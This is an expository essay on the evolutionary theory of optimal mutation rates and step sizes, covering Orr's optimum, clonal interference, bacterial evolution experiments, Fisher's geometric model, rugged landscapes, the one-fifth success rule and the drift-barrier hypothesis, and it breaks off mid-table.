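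Beneficial mutations raise the mutation rate in the same way, because an inaccurate enzyme occasionally produces one and the gene for the enzyme spreads with it. In both cases, selection acts on that gene only through the mutations the enzyme causes elsewhere in the genome.

Checking and repairing DNA takes time and energy, which also favors a higher mutation rate. A cell that does less of it may grow faster even if no useful mutation ever appears. Experiments on several viruses have shown a trade-off between fast and accurate copying. In yeast, Liu and Zhang found that deleting a gene called PSP2 lowered the mutation rate by 42%. Yeast without the gene grows more slowly in some media and faster in others, and is worse at recycling its own components when nitrogen runs short. Nobody yet knows whether the slower growth causes the greater accuracy or just accompanies it.

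### The rate of fastest adaptation

In 2000 the evolutionary geneticist Allen Orr calculated the mutation rate at which an asexual population adapts fastest. Wilke sets out the formulas behind Orr's result in *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*. In a population of N individuals with U new mutations per genome, N·U·p beneficial mutations appear each generation, where p is the small share of mutations that help. The rest are harmful, so U is nearly equal to the genomic deleterious mutation rate.

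Most of these beneficial mutations fail. Orr assumed that a typical harmful mutation costs more than a typical beneficial one gains, so a beneficial mutation can take over the population only if it arises in a genome without harmful ones. As in Muller's ratchet, the share of such clean genomes is e^(−U/s), with s the harm done by one mutation. Even in a clean genome, a mutation with benefit b has only about a 2b chance of escaping loss by drift. The number of successful mutations per generation is therefore

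2·N·U·p·b·e^(−U/s)

Only the product U·e^(−U/s) depends on the mutation rate. Its slope is e^(−U/s)·(1 − U/s), so it rises until U = s and falls after that. Adaptation is therefore fastest when U, the number of new mutations per genome, equals s, the typical harm of one mutation.

The table shows this for s = 0.02. The Evolution textbook's *Chapter 23 Answers* uses the values in the table's first row in an exercise. The last column gives the mutation load, which is 1 − e^(−U) when each harmful mutation reduces fitness by the same factor.

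| New mutations per genome (U) | Clean genomes | Speed of adaptation, as a share of the maximum | Mutation load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 90% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 82% | 1.0% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 0.04 | 14% | 74% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 18% |

At U = 0.1, five times the optimum, adaptation runs at about 9% of its maximum rate. At a fifth of the optimum, it would still run at 45%. Too low a mutation rate slows adaptation less because the supply of beneficial mutations falls only in proportion to U, while too high a rate reduces the share of clean genomes exponentially.

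Changing the population size, the share of mutations that help, or how much they help raises or lowers the curve without moving its peak. In this model, the best rate for finding improvements depends only on how harmful the failures are.

Real mutations vary in how much harm they do, so the s in the formula is the harmonic mean of their effects, which depends mostly on the mildest ones. If half of the harmful mutations reduce fitness by 10% and half reduce it by 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% but the harmonic mean is 1.8%. Selection takes roughly 1/s generations to remove a harmful mutation, so the milder kind stays in the population ten times as long and affects more genomes.

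This dependence on mild mutations is also the formula's weakest point. Wilke simulated populations whose harmful mutations had a harmonic mean effect of 5%. Up to U = 0.05, the number of successful beneficial mutations agreed with the theory. Above that rate, more succeeded than predicted, because a large enough benefit can make up for slight damage elsewhere in the genome. If some mutations do almost no harm, the harmonic mean approaches zero and the theory predicts that hardly any beneficial mutations succeed, but in Wilke's simulations of that case, about as many succeeded as before.

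Johnson and Barton (2002), in *The effect of deleterious alleles on adaptation in asexual populations*, estimated the optimal rate without assuming that harm outweighs benefit. A later simulation study, *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate*, contradicts Orr more directly. Its optimum rose with the size of the benefits and of the population, and harmful effects made little difference unless slightly harmful mutations were very common. Liu and Zhang instead expect the optimum to fall as the population grows, because selection in a larger population acts on milder mutations, which lowers the harmonic mean and therefore Orr's optimum. U = s is therefore a reasonable guide where a typical fault does more harm than a typical improvement does good, and is probably too low elsewhere.

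The formula also assumes that a lineage can't separate its good changes from its bad ones. Recombination can separate them in sexual organisms, and a programmer can do so by keeping one edit and reverting another. The share of clean genomes then matters much less.

### When improvements compete

Two beneficial mutations that arise in different asexual individuals can't combine in one genome. The two lineages compete, and usually only one mutation takes over. This competition, called clonal interference, wastes part of the supply of beneficial mutations.

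Wilke cites estimates for laboratory cultures of *E. coli* with an effective population of 33 million. Beneficial mutations appeared in about six cells per 100 million per generation and raised fitness by 2.4% on average. A mutation with benefit b takes about (2/b)·ln N generations to spread through an effective population of N, or roughly 1,400 generations for an average beneficial mutation in these cultures. By Wilke's formulas, about 15 mutations with larger benefits would arise and escape early loss in that time. An average beneficial mutation therefore has almost no chance of spreading through the whole population. The mutations that do spread have a mean benefit of about 8.6%, compared with 4.8% if beneficial mutations didn't compete.

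By the same formulas, a population ten times as large would adapt only 2.4 times as fast in this example, compared with ten times as fast without competition. Adaptation has no hard speed limit as long as larger improvements remain to be found, but each further increase in supply brings a smaller gain.

Competition does not change Orr's optimum, because the mutation rate still enters Wilke's formulas only through U·e^(−U/s), and the rate that maximises this product also maximises the speed of adaptation. But missing the optimum reduces the speed less than it would without competition. In the larger of the two populations, cutting the supply of usable mutations to 9% would reduce the speed only to 37%.

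De Visser and colleagues tested these diminishing returns in 1999, in an experiment that Wilke reviews. They followed *E. coli* for 1,000 generations at two population sizes and three mutation rates, with each variable spanning about a hundredfold range. Except at the lowest mutation rate, neither variable changed the speed of adaptation much. Clonal interference predicts diminishing returns, but Wilke doubts that it alone explains such a flat plateau. The highest mutation rate may have been close to U = s, where adaptation stops speeding up anyway. Adaptation in the large populations also slowed after about 500 generations, which suggests that they were running out of beneficial mutations.

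A large supply of improvements can also make harmful mutations more damaging. *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2011) reports simulations in which harmful mutations rarely changed the size of successful improvements when improvements were scarce or competed one against another. When several improvements accumulated in the same lineages, harmful mutations accumulated too and reduced fitness significantly.

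### The fastest rate is not the fittest rate

In the table for s = 0.02, adaptation is fastest at U = 0.02, but the load is smallest at U = 0, so the best mutation rate depends on which measure is used. If the environment never changes and greater copying accuracy has no drawbacks, mutation can only lower the fitness of a population that has already found the best sequence.

The second answer rises above zero if greater accuracy reduces fitness. Suppose that achieving a mutation rate U reduces fitness by a fraction c/U, so that each halving of the rate doubles the reduction. The load is about U when U is small, so the total loss is about U + c/U, which is smallest at U = √c. If c is one in a million, the best steady rate is 0.001, with a total loss of 0.2%. This optimum depends on how much fitness is lost to accuracy, while Orr's depends on how much harm mutations do, so there is no reason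 to expect the two to be equal.

Mutation load also lowers a population's fitness continuously, while the gains from adaptation come only in the long term, as Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) point out in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. Consider a population of 10,000 with U = s = 0.02, in which one mutation in 10,000 is beneficial and raises fitness by 1% on average. By Wilke's formulas, a beneficial mutation takes over about once every 6,800 generations, and those that succeed raise fitness by about 2%. The first success therefore only offsets the 2% load that the population has carried all along, and until then a perfect copier would have done better.

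### Minimum rates in a changing environment

If the environment keeps changing, a perfect copier eventually fails. *Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* (Nilsson and Snoad, 1999) adapts Eigen's model to a moving fitness peak. Every τ generations, the peak moves to a sequence that differs by one letter. The population keeps up only if some of its members already have the new sequence and multiply enough before the next move. The mutation rate therefore has a minimum as well as a maximum.

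Nilsson and Snoad used sequences of two kinds of letter. With 50 letters and a fivefold advantage for the best sequence, a peak that stays still allows a per-site mutation rate, u, of up to 0.032. If the peak moves every second generation, the maximum falls to 0.012, because the best sequence has to regrow from a few copies each time. The minimum is about 0.0003. Between the two, the best rate for a sequence of n letters is approximately

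u = 1/(σ·τ·n)

where σ is the advantage of the best sequence, as before. Here the best rate is 0.002, or one error in every ten copies. In general, it amounts to one error per στ copies, which is about the number of copies that one molecule of the best sequence makes between moves.

The minimum is roughly e^(−(σ−1)τ), which becomes extremely small when the peak moves slowly. With a sixfold advantage and a move every ten generations, it is about 10^(−22). This figure applies only to an infinite population. A population of a million mutating at that rate would almost never contain the mutant it needed when the peak moved, so its minimum must be far higher. Nilsson and Snoad acknowledge that finite populations change this limit significantly.

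If the peak moves too fast, no mutation rate lets a lineage follow it, so even a lineage that can freely set its own rate can fail. A sequence of 50 letters needs an advantage of at least 7.8 to follow a peak that moves every generation, and one of 5,000 letters needs 13. If the peak moves only every 50 generations, an advantage of about 1.2 is enough even for the longer sequence.

Kamp, Wilke and colleagues applied a similar model to viruses in *Viral evolution under the pressure of an adaptive immune system*. A virus's environment changes because the immune system learns to recognise it. They found that a virus does best with one mutation per genome in the time the immune system takes to adapt to a new strain. For HIV, this predicts 0.02 to 0.36 mutations per genome per generation, and the measured rate is 0.22. The agreement is weak evidence that HIV has reached its optimum, because the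 predicted range spans a factor of 18.

### How long the population has to adapt

A single sudden change favours different mutation rates from a steady series of changes. Stich, Manrubia and Lázaro (2010), in *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations*, simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 50 letters long. Molecules whose folded shape was closer to a target shape copied themselves faster. The populations evolved toward one target for 8,000 generations at a fixed mutation rate. Stich and colleagues then changed the target and tried six mutation rates for the next 200 generations.

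The table gives average distances from the target, counted in pairs of letters that would have to open or close, so lower numbers are better. When the target changed, every population was 25 to 27 pairs from the new one.

| Earlier rate per letter | Distance from the old target | Distance from the new target after 40 generations at the same rate | Best distance after 40 generations, and the rate that gave it |
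|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 22.9 | 19.4 at 0.02 |
| 0.002 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 11.5 at 0.005 |
| 0.005 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 13.9 at 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 14.5 | 13.7 at 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 15.1 at 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 11.8 at 0.002 |

In a constant environment, the lowest mutation rate was best. After the environment changed, populations with a history of accurate copying benefited from mutating more, because they had little variety for selection to act on. Populations with a history of frequent errors benefited from mutating less, because they already contained molecules fairly close to the new target, which further errors would have destroyed. The best rate also depended on how many generations had passed since the change.

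The comparison between earlier rates is less reliable than the comparison between new rates. Stich and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times, but for each earlier rate they started every run from the same randomly chosen population. The large gap between the first two rows may therefore be due to which populations happened to be chosen. Within a row, every run starts from the same population, so only the new rate differs.

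### Experiments with bacteria

Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, looked for the optimal mutation rate in living cells. They engineered four strains of *E. coli* with rates from 0.00034 to 0.036 point mutations per genome per generation. Eight populations of each strain then evolved for about 3,000 generations in a simple glucose medium. The researchers measured fitness as maximum growth rate, and the table gives the increase over each strain's ancestor, with standard errors.

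| Mutation rate | Increase after 1,000 generations | Increase after 3,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Second lowest | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 1.0 ± 0.2 |
| Second highest | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Highest | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |

The strain with the highest mutation rate was ahead after 1,000 generations and last after 3,000. If the experiment had stopped early, it would have supported the opposite conclusion about high mutation rates.

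The final averages alone are not conclusive, since the gap between 1.1 and 0.6 is less than twice its standard error. The histories of individual populations are more convincing. At the highest mutation rate, most of the populations that ended with low fitness had first gained fitness and then lost it, as one would expect if harmful mutations were accumulating.

The strains also differed in other ways besides their mutation rates. The ancestor with the second-highest rate grew much more slowly than the others, which left it more room to improve. The ancestor with the highest rate already had mutations at 64 sites before the researchers divided it into eight populations, and those populations evolved much lower mutation rates during the experiment. Sprouffske and colleagues tested two evolved populations of each strain in 96 stressful environments. The two populations from the strain with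 the highest rate and their ancestor all failed to grow in any of these environments, so mutations during the 3,000 generations of the experiment can't fully explain the evolved populations' failure.

Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, tested more strains over a much shorter time. They exposed 12 mutator strains of *E. coli* and the original strain to five antibiotics, with four populations for each combination, or 260 in all. Each day for nine days (about 70 generations), they started the next round with cells from the highest dose at which a population still grew well. Resistance rose at a speed roughly proportional to the strain's mutation rate, except in the strain with the highest rate.

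That strain gained about one single-letter change in its genes per generation, compared with roughly 0.1 in the next-fastest group. It adapted significantly more slowly than that group under two antibiotics that stop bacteria from growing. There was no significant difference under three antibiotics that kill bacteria.

About 0.1 mutations per genome still sped up adaptation in the antibiotic experiment, while 0.036 was eventually too many in the glucose experiment. The experiments' different durations probably explain part of this. A harmful mutation that reduces fitness by 2% takes around 50 generations to reach its balance with selection, and the ratchet takes longer still, so a nine-day test ends before a high mutation rate has done all its damage. Antibiotics also make a few mutations extremely beneficial, so a resistant cell can succeed despite several minor faults. Shibai and colleagues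 also used resistance as their measure of fitness, so they could have missed damage to other functions.

In two other experiments, higher mutation rates evolved rather than being set in advance. In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*, six of 12 populations evolved higher mutation rates over 50,000 generations, and Liu and Zhang note that these six adapted faster than the rest. Nobody assigned the rates at random, though, and a mutator often becomes common because it has already produced a good mutation. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, *E. coli* under near-lethal ethanol stress repeatedly evolved high mutation rates as the ethanol concentration rose, and the rates fell once the cells had adapted.

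*Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* reports a counterexample in which bacteria with very high mutation rates ended up no fitter than normal ones. Their mutation rates had evolved toward the normal rate, which may be why.

Kamp and colleagues cite *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates*, a study of bacteria in the mouse gut by Giraud and colleagues (2001), as further evidence that mutators can have an advantage in challenging conditions.

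In most of these comparisons, researchers raised the mutation rate by disabling a repair gene, which may change the cell in other ways and gives only a few fixed rates. To avoid these problems, Sherer and Kuhlman (2020), in *Escherichia coli with a Tunable Point Mutation Rate for Evolution Experiments*, built a strain whose mutation rate experimenters can adjust continuously, so they can use the same strain at every rate.

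### Does selection hold the rate in place?

If opposing forces keep the mutation rate at an intermediate value, natural strains should differ less in their rates than they would without selection on the rate. Liu and Zhang tested this by comparing seven natural yeast strains with the lines in which they had let mutations accumulate almost without selection. They used those lines to measure how much new mutations add to the variation in mutation rate each generation. Without selection on the rate, the variation among natural strains should equal that amount multiplied by four times the effective population size, or about 40 million.

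The actual ratio was at most 74,000, 540 times too small. When Liu and Zhang separated mutations that lower the mutation rate from those that raise it, the variation among natural strains was still hundreds of times too small in both cases. Selection therefore appears to remove yeast with mutation rates that are too low as well as too high.

Seven strains are a small sample, and Liu and Zhang had to correct for the deleted repair gene, but the resulting errors would have to be very large to explain a gap of several hundredfold. A comparison with a sister species is also consistent with their result. After nearly three billion generations of separation, the two species' single-letter mutation rates differ by only a factor of about three.

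The result contradicts the main rival answer to Sturtevant's question, the drift barrier, under which selection always favours a lower rate until the benefit becomes too small to outweigh drift. It does not show whether beneficial mutations or the burden of accurate copying keeps the rate up. Liu and Zhang think the burden of accurate copying is the more likely steady cause. Selection for beneficial mutations comes and goes with the environment, and in sexual organisms recombination soon separates a variant that raises the mutation rate from the good mutations it produced. They also estimated Orr's optimum for asexual populations of different sizes and found that organisms generally mutate more often than it predicts. If they are right, yeast makes copying errors mainly because avoiding them would be too great a burden, and faster adaptation is only an occasional benefit.

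## Step size: how large a single change should be

Orr's formula for the best mutation rate takes the harm done by a typical mutation as given. But both that harm and the chance that a mutation helps depend on the mutation's size. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher used a geometric model, still standard in the field, to work out how the chance of helping falls as mutations get larger.

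### Fisher's geometric model

Imagine a design with n adjustable traits, such as the spacing between the lenses of a microscope. The design is a point in n-dimensional space. Each trait has one best value, and together these values mark another point, the optimum. Fitness depends only on the distance z between the two points. A mutation moves the design a distance r in a random direction, which alters every trait a little.

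The mutation helps if it ends closer to the optimum than it began, inside the sphere that is centered on the optimum and passes through the starting point. Over a very short distance the sphere's surface is almost flat, so nearly half of all directions lead inside. A step longer than the sphere's diameter, 2z, always ends outside. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) quotes Fisher's formula for three traits, which gives a step of length r a ½(1 − r/2z) chance of helping. If z is 1, a step of 0.4 helps 40% of the time.

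More traits make large steps much riskier. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give Fisher's result for large n, which amounts to a chance of

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 100 traits and z = 1, a step of 0.02 helps 46% of the time, a step of 0.2 helps 16% of the time, and a step of 0.4 only 2%.

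The chance falls so fast because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction of the optimum. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 for a perfectly aimed step. For a random step with n traits, its size is typically about 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 traits, and it is negative as often as positive. At distance z from the optimum, a step of length r with cosine c brings the design closer by about rc − r²/2z, where the second term is the loss from moving sideways. With z = 1 and r = 0.4, a step with cosine 0.1 gains 0.04 from the first term but loses 0.08 from the second, so a step of that length helps only if its cosine is above 0.2. At r = 0.02, a step with cosine 0.1 gains 0.002 and loses only 0.0002.

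Lucky and unlucky directions cancel out, but an untested random change of length r still moves a design at distance z from the optimum about r²/2z farther away on average. Doubling the length of the change quadruples the average harm.

### Why the smallest steps are not the best

Fisher concluded that adaptation depends on small mutations. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that small improvements are the most easily lost. A helpful mutation's chance of surviving random drift is only about twice its fitness benefit, so a population loses about 99.8% of mutations that raise fitness by 0.1%, but only about 90% of those that raise it by 5%. Because small mutations are more likely to help but less likely to survive when they do, mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

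Tiny steps also make little progress, a disadvantage separate from drift. The table shows both effects for 100 traits and z = 1. The last two columns give the average progress per mutation as a share of the best possible. One column applies if selection keeps every improvement, and the other if an improvement's chance of survival is proportional to its benefit.

| Step length r | Chance that the step helps | Progress if every improvement survives | Progress if drift can remove improvements |
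|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 98% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

The best step length is about 0.12 if every improvement survives and about 0.19 if drift removes most of the small ones. An engineer who can repeat a noisy test until small gains show up is closer to the first case, while one who tests each change once is closer to the second. In both cases, a step several times too long is worse than one several times too short.

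### A few large steps and many small ones

Kimura's argument covers a single step, but a population usually needs many to reach an optimum. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, simulated the full sequence of steps toward a fixed optimum with 25 traits. The sizes of the successful mutations followed a nearly exponential distribution, with few large and many small. The pattern was much the same whether populations had covered 75%, 90% or 95% of the distance. It held whenever small mutations arose more often than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the initial distance. It also held when mutations of all sizes were equally common.

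*The Population Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr, 2002) also reports that successive steps get shorter by a nearly constant proportion. If each step averaged 90% of the length of the one before, for example, the tenth would average 39% of the length of the first. This fits Fisher's formula, in which the best length is proportional to the remaining distance. The largest step is still far longer, on average, than Fisher's argument suggested.

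Genetic studies offer some support. Orr's 1999 paper cites evidence that as few as five regions of the genome account for the striking differences in form between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte. But such studies detect large effects more easily than small ones, and they exaggerate effects when samples are small. Orr called the data only "crudely consistent" with an exponential distribution.

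More complex designs adapt more slowly. The best step length is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of traits, so it halves when the number of traits quadruples. Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. Even if selection keeps every improvement and the step length is always ideal, average progress is only about 0.2z/n per mutation, where z is the distance to the optimum. Halving that distance then takes about 340 mutations with 100 traits and 3,400 with 1,000.

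### Steps with a known direction

Someone who understands a design can choose a direction that is better than random, which permits longer steps. We can calculate how much longer with elementary geometry, but the calculation is an illustration within Fisher's model and no experiment supports it.

Suppose a step of length r has cosine c with the direction of the optimum. The new distance is then

√(z² − 2zrc + r²)

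This distance is less than z only if r is below 2zc. It is smallest when r equals zc, which leaves a distance of z√(1 − c²). The table shows the case z = 1.

| Cosine c | Longest step that helps | Best step | Distance left after the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 44% |

The cosine in the first row is roughly what a random change would have by chance with 100 traits. A designer who knows enough to reach a cosine of 0.5 can take steps five times as long, each removing 13% of the remaining distance instead of 0.5%.

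A design closer to the optimum needs smaller steps. If the cosine of the angle between a step and the direction to the optimum is 0.5, the ideal step size at a distance of 1 is 0.5. At a distance of 0.1, the same step leaves the design 0.46 from the optimum, more than four times as far as before.

In practice a designer has to estimate both z and c. If the estimate of zc is twice the true value, the step that looks ideal gains nothing, and any larger overestimate makes the design worse. If the estimate is half the true value, the step still achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in squared distance. A designer who is unsure of the aim should therefore take a shorter step than the one that looks ideal.

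### Where the geometry breaks down

In Fisher's model, all traits are independent and equally important, every mutation can affect all of them, and there is one fixed optimum. Orr wrote in 2002 that such a model can train intuition but "cannot be taken literally".

Correlated traits can make the safe step much shorter than it is in Fisher's model. A jar and its lid can both be wider or narrower without much harm, but a small mismatch between them ruins the design. Suppose the pair fits correctly but is 1 unit away from its best overall size, and an error in fit does 100 times as much harm as the same error in size. In Fisher's round landscape, where errors in every direction do equal harm, a step whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction to the optimum would help at any length up to 1.8 units. If all the step's sideways movement affects the fit, the limit falls to 0.09 units.

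The assumption that every mutation affects every trait can also mislead. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* uses a version of the model in which a mutation affects only some of the traits. Confining a change to one part of a design permits a larger step only if most of the fault is in that part. Suppose the distance from the optimum is z = 1, all of it in three of 100 traits. A step of 0.4 that changes only those three helps 40% of the time, compared with 2% for one that changes all 100. But if all 100 traits are equally far off, the three account for a distance of only 0.17, so a step of 0.4 confined to them always increases the distance from the optimum.

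Orr concluded that more complex organisms take smaller steps toward a fixed optimum. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that they can take larger steps when the optimum moves, because they wait longer for a helpful mutation and the optimum can move further away in the meantime.

The simplest versions of the theory also assume that one mutation spreads at a time. Simulations in *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* show groups of helpful mutations spreading together, as they do in laboratory populations of microbes. The size of a successful change then depends partly on how many mutations spread together.

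Finally, Fisher's space is continuous and unlimited, while sequences have a finite number of letters. *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* (2012) notes that in a finite space of sequences, the number of letter changes most likely to bring improvement depends on the distance to the optimum. If 90 of the 100 switches in the earlier machine are wrong, flipping one at random helps 90% of the time, and flipping 11 helps in all but about one case in 15,000. If 90 are right, flipping one helps 10% of the time, and flipping 11 helps only about once in 15,000 attempts. Small changes are safest for a design that is already good, but a very bad design can be more likely to gain from a large one.

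### Landscapes with many peaks

There can be several peaks even when only one set of trait values is best. Suppose a trait is 1.0 short of its best value, and the only available changes add 0.8 and 0.7. Either change alone is an improvement, leaving the trait 0.2 or 0.3 short, but together they overshoot by 0.5. A lineage that makes the 0.7 change first is stuck, because adding the 0.8 change or undoing the 0.7 change would make it worse. Hwang and colleagues found that the number of such peaks grows exponentially with the number of available mutations, even for an organism with only one trait.

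The biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin started from the opposite extreme, a landscape in which each design's fitness is independent of its neighbours'. If designs have 20 on/off switches, one design in 21 is a local peak, fitter than all 20 designs that differ from it by one switch. There are about a million possible designs, so a lineage can get stuck on any of roughly 50,000 peaks.

Escaping a peak may take two mutations at once. Orr (2002) estimates the waiting time at around 1/u² generations, where u is the per-site mutation rate. If u is one in a billion, that is 10^18 generations, which rules out most such escapes except in very large populations or where mutation is frequent. An engineer can avoid this wait by changing both parts of a design together.

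A larger jump can carry a design away from its local peak. In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin (1987) consider "long jumps", which change so many parts at once that the new design's fitness is unrelated to the old one's. A successful jump lands at random among the designs that are better than the current one, so on average only half of those are better than the new design. The wait for the next success therefore roughly doubles each time, and after ten successes it is about 1,000 times as long as at first.

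The doubling rule is slightly too optimistic, because an unusually good jump is especially hard to beat. Long jumps quickly improve on a bad design but very slowly on a good one. Starting from a randomly chosen design, 1,000 long jumps produce an average of 6.5 improvements, and a million produce 13.4.

A successful jump can still bring benefits beyond its immediate gain. *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) used Kauffman's NK model, in which the number of interactions between sites determines how rugged the landscape is. The simulated genomes could undergo small mutations as well as inversions, which reverse the order of a stretch of the sequence. After a long wait, an inversion that raised fitness set off a burst of further changes.

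Kauffman and Levin also found that on many rugged landscapes, as designs become more complex, the local peaks within reach fall closer to the average of all designs. At a fixed mutation rate, greater complexity also often prevents selection from bringing a population to peaks that small steps could reach, a problem closely related to Eigen's error threshold.

Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2014), in *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes*, cite growing evidence that real fitness landscapes are rugged but smoother than completely random ones, which are an extreme case. On these smoother landscapes, nearby designs tend to perform alike, so the current design's performance helps predict that of its neighbours. This information is more valuable the better the current design is.

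*Optimal search on a technology landscape* (Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, 2000) applied this idea to firms looking for better production methods. A firm with a poor or average method does best to search far from it, and the best search distance shrinks as the method improves. A patent application by the same three, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape*, claims a procedure that calculates the best distance from the current production method and then looks for a more efficient one at that distance.

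A simple case shows why the distance shrinks. Suppose the performance of all possible designs follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The current design's performance has a correlation of 0.95 with that of a nearby design and no correlation with that of a distant one. Count the gain from a trial as zero if the new design is no better than the current one. If the current design is average, the average gain is 0.40 from trying a distant design and 0.12 from trying a nearby one. If the current design is three standard deviations above average, those gains fall to 0.0004 and 0.06.

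This advice assumes the searcher knows how quickly similarity in performance fades with distance, which is hard to know in advance for a new technology. It also assumes a failed trial does no lasting damage.

### The one-fifth success rule

In most real problems, nobody knows the distance to the optimum or the number of traits that matter. In the early 1970s the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg, who used random variation and selection to optimise technical designs, proposed a rule that needs neither. The designer tries a batch of random changes of a given typical size and counts how many improve the design. If more than one in five do, the next changes are made larger, and if fewer do, they are made smaller.

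Rechenberg based the target on two idealised landscapes. On a smooth round hill like Fisher's, progress is fastest when about 27% of changes succeed, which is the success rate at the best length of 0.12 found above. In a narrow corridor, progress is fastest when about 18% succeed. One in five is a convenient value between the two.

The compromise loses little speed in Fisher's model. With 100 traits and a distance of z = 1 from the optimum, one-fifth of changes succeed at a step length of about 0.17. Progress at that length is 93% of the maximum if every improvement survives, and 99% if drift can remove improvements. The rule also adjusts step length to the remaining distance without measuring that distance. When the design is 0.1 from the optimum, steps of 0.17 almost never help, so the rule shortens them to about a tenth of that length.

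The rule does worst where there are many peaks. At a local peak, every small change fails, so the rule keeps shortening the step even if a much better design is one long jump away. It also shortens the step on a plateau, where small changes don't affect the score, even though escaping requires longer steps. In a narrow, curved valley, the rule settles on steps short enough to stay inside, and progress can become extremely slow.

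Rechenberg's calculation also treats failures as harmless, because the search keeps the old design whenever the new one is worse. If tests miss some harmful changes, those changes accumulate, and their average size matters as well as the share of changes that succeed.

The one-in-five target is also wrong for well-aimed changes. If every step has the same cosine c, all steps shorter than 2zc succeed and all longer ones fail. The best length is zc, where every step succeeds, but the rule would keep lengthening the steps until they were close to 2zc, where they gain almost nothing.

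## The drift barrier: why error correction stops improving

An engineer can choose how large the next change will be. A cell's mutation rate depends on the enzymes that copy and repair its DNA, and those enzymes evolved too. Selection for useful mutations or against the burden of accuracy could each explain why they still make errors. The drift-barrier hypothesis, which Liu and Zhang's yeast results seem to contradict, needs neither. The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch proposed it in 2010 in *Evolution of the mutation rate*. Selection usually favours fewer mutations. As the rate falls, though, each further improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations and so gives a smaller advantage. Once the advantage is below about 1/Ne, drift decides whether the improvement spreads, and accuracy stops improving. (In an AI lineage, noise in the tests that compare versions could play the part of drift.)

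### How selection acts on a mutator

A mutator is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate of its carriers, and an antimutator lowers it. Lynch (2016), writing with six colleagues in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, builds on a calculation by Kimura, in which a mutator's disadvantage is the product of three quantities:

ΔU × s × t

Here ΔU is the number of extra harmful mutations the mutator causes per genome per generation, s is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness, and t is the average number of generations that the mutator and such a mutation stay together in the same line of descent.

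In an asexual population, a mutator allele stays with the harmful mutations it causes until selection eliminates the descendants that carry them. This takes about 1/s generations, where s is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. The mutator's disadvantage is s × ΔU × t, where ΔU is the number of harmful mutations it adds per genome copy and t is the number of generations they stay together. Since t is 1/s, the disadvantage is ΔU. If a mutator adds one harmful mutation per 1,000 genome copies, its carriers eventually become 0.1% less fit, whether each mutation reduces fitness by 1% or 10%. This takes time because a new mutator starts out in a genome with none of the extra mutations.

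Sexual reproduction separates a mutator from its mutations much sooner. If they are on different chromosomes, an offspring that inherits one has only an even chance of inheriting the other, so they stay together for about two generations on average. The disadvantage is then about 2sΔU. With s = 0.02, that is 4% of the disadvantage in an asexual population. Lynch puts the average s below 0.1, so recombination weakens selection on the mutation rate by at least 80%. Simulations by Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, a 2026 review, agree fairly well with the formula. In them, an antimutator was 6.4 times as likely to take over an asexual population as a sexual one. The formula gives a ratio of about seven for mutations that each reduce fitness by 7%.

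### A small population and a large one

If each available improvement halves the mutation rate, its advantage in an asexual population is U/2, the number of harmful mutations it prevents per genome. The table shows this advantage divided by 1/Ne, the strength of drift, for populations of 1,000 and one million.

| U before the improvement | Advantage of halving it | Advantage relative to drift, Ne = 1,000 | Advantage relative to drift, Ne = 1 million |
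|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 50 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00005% | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

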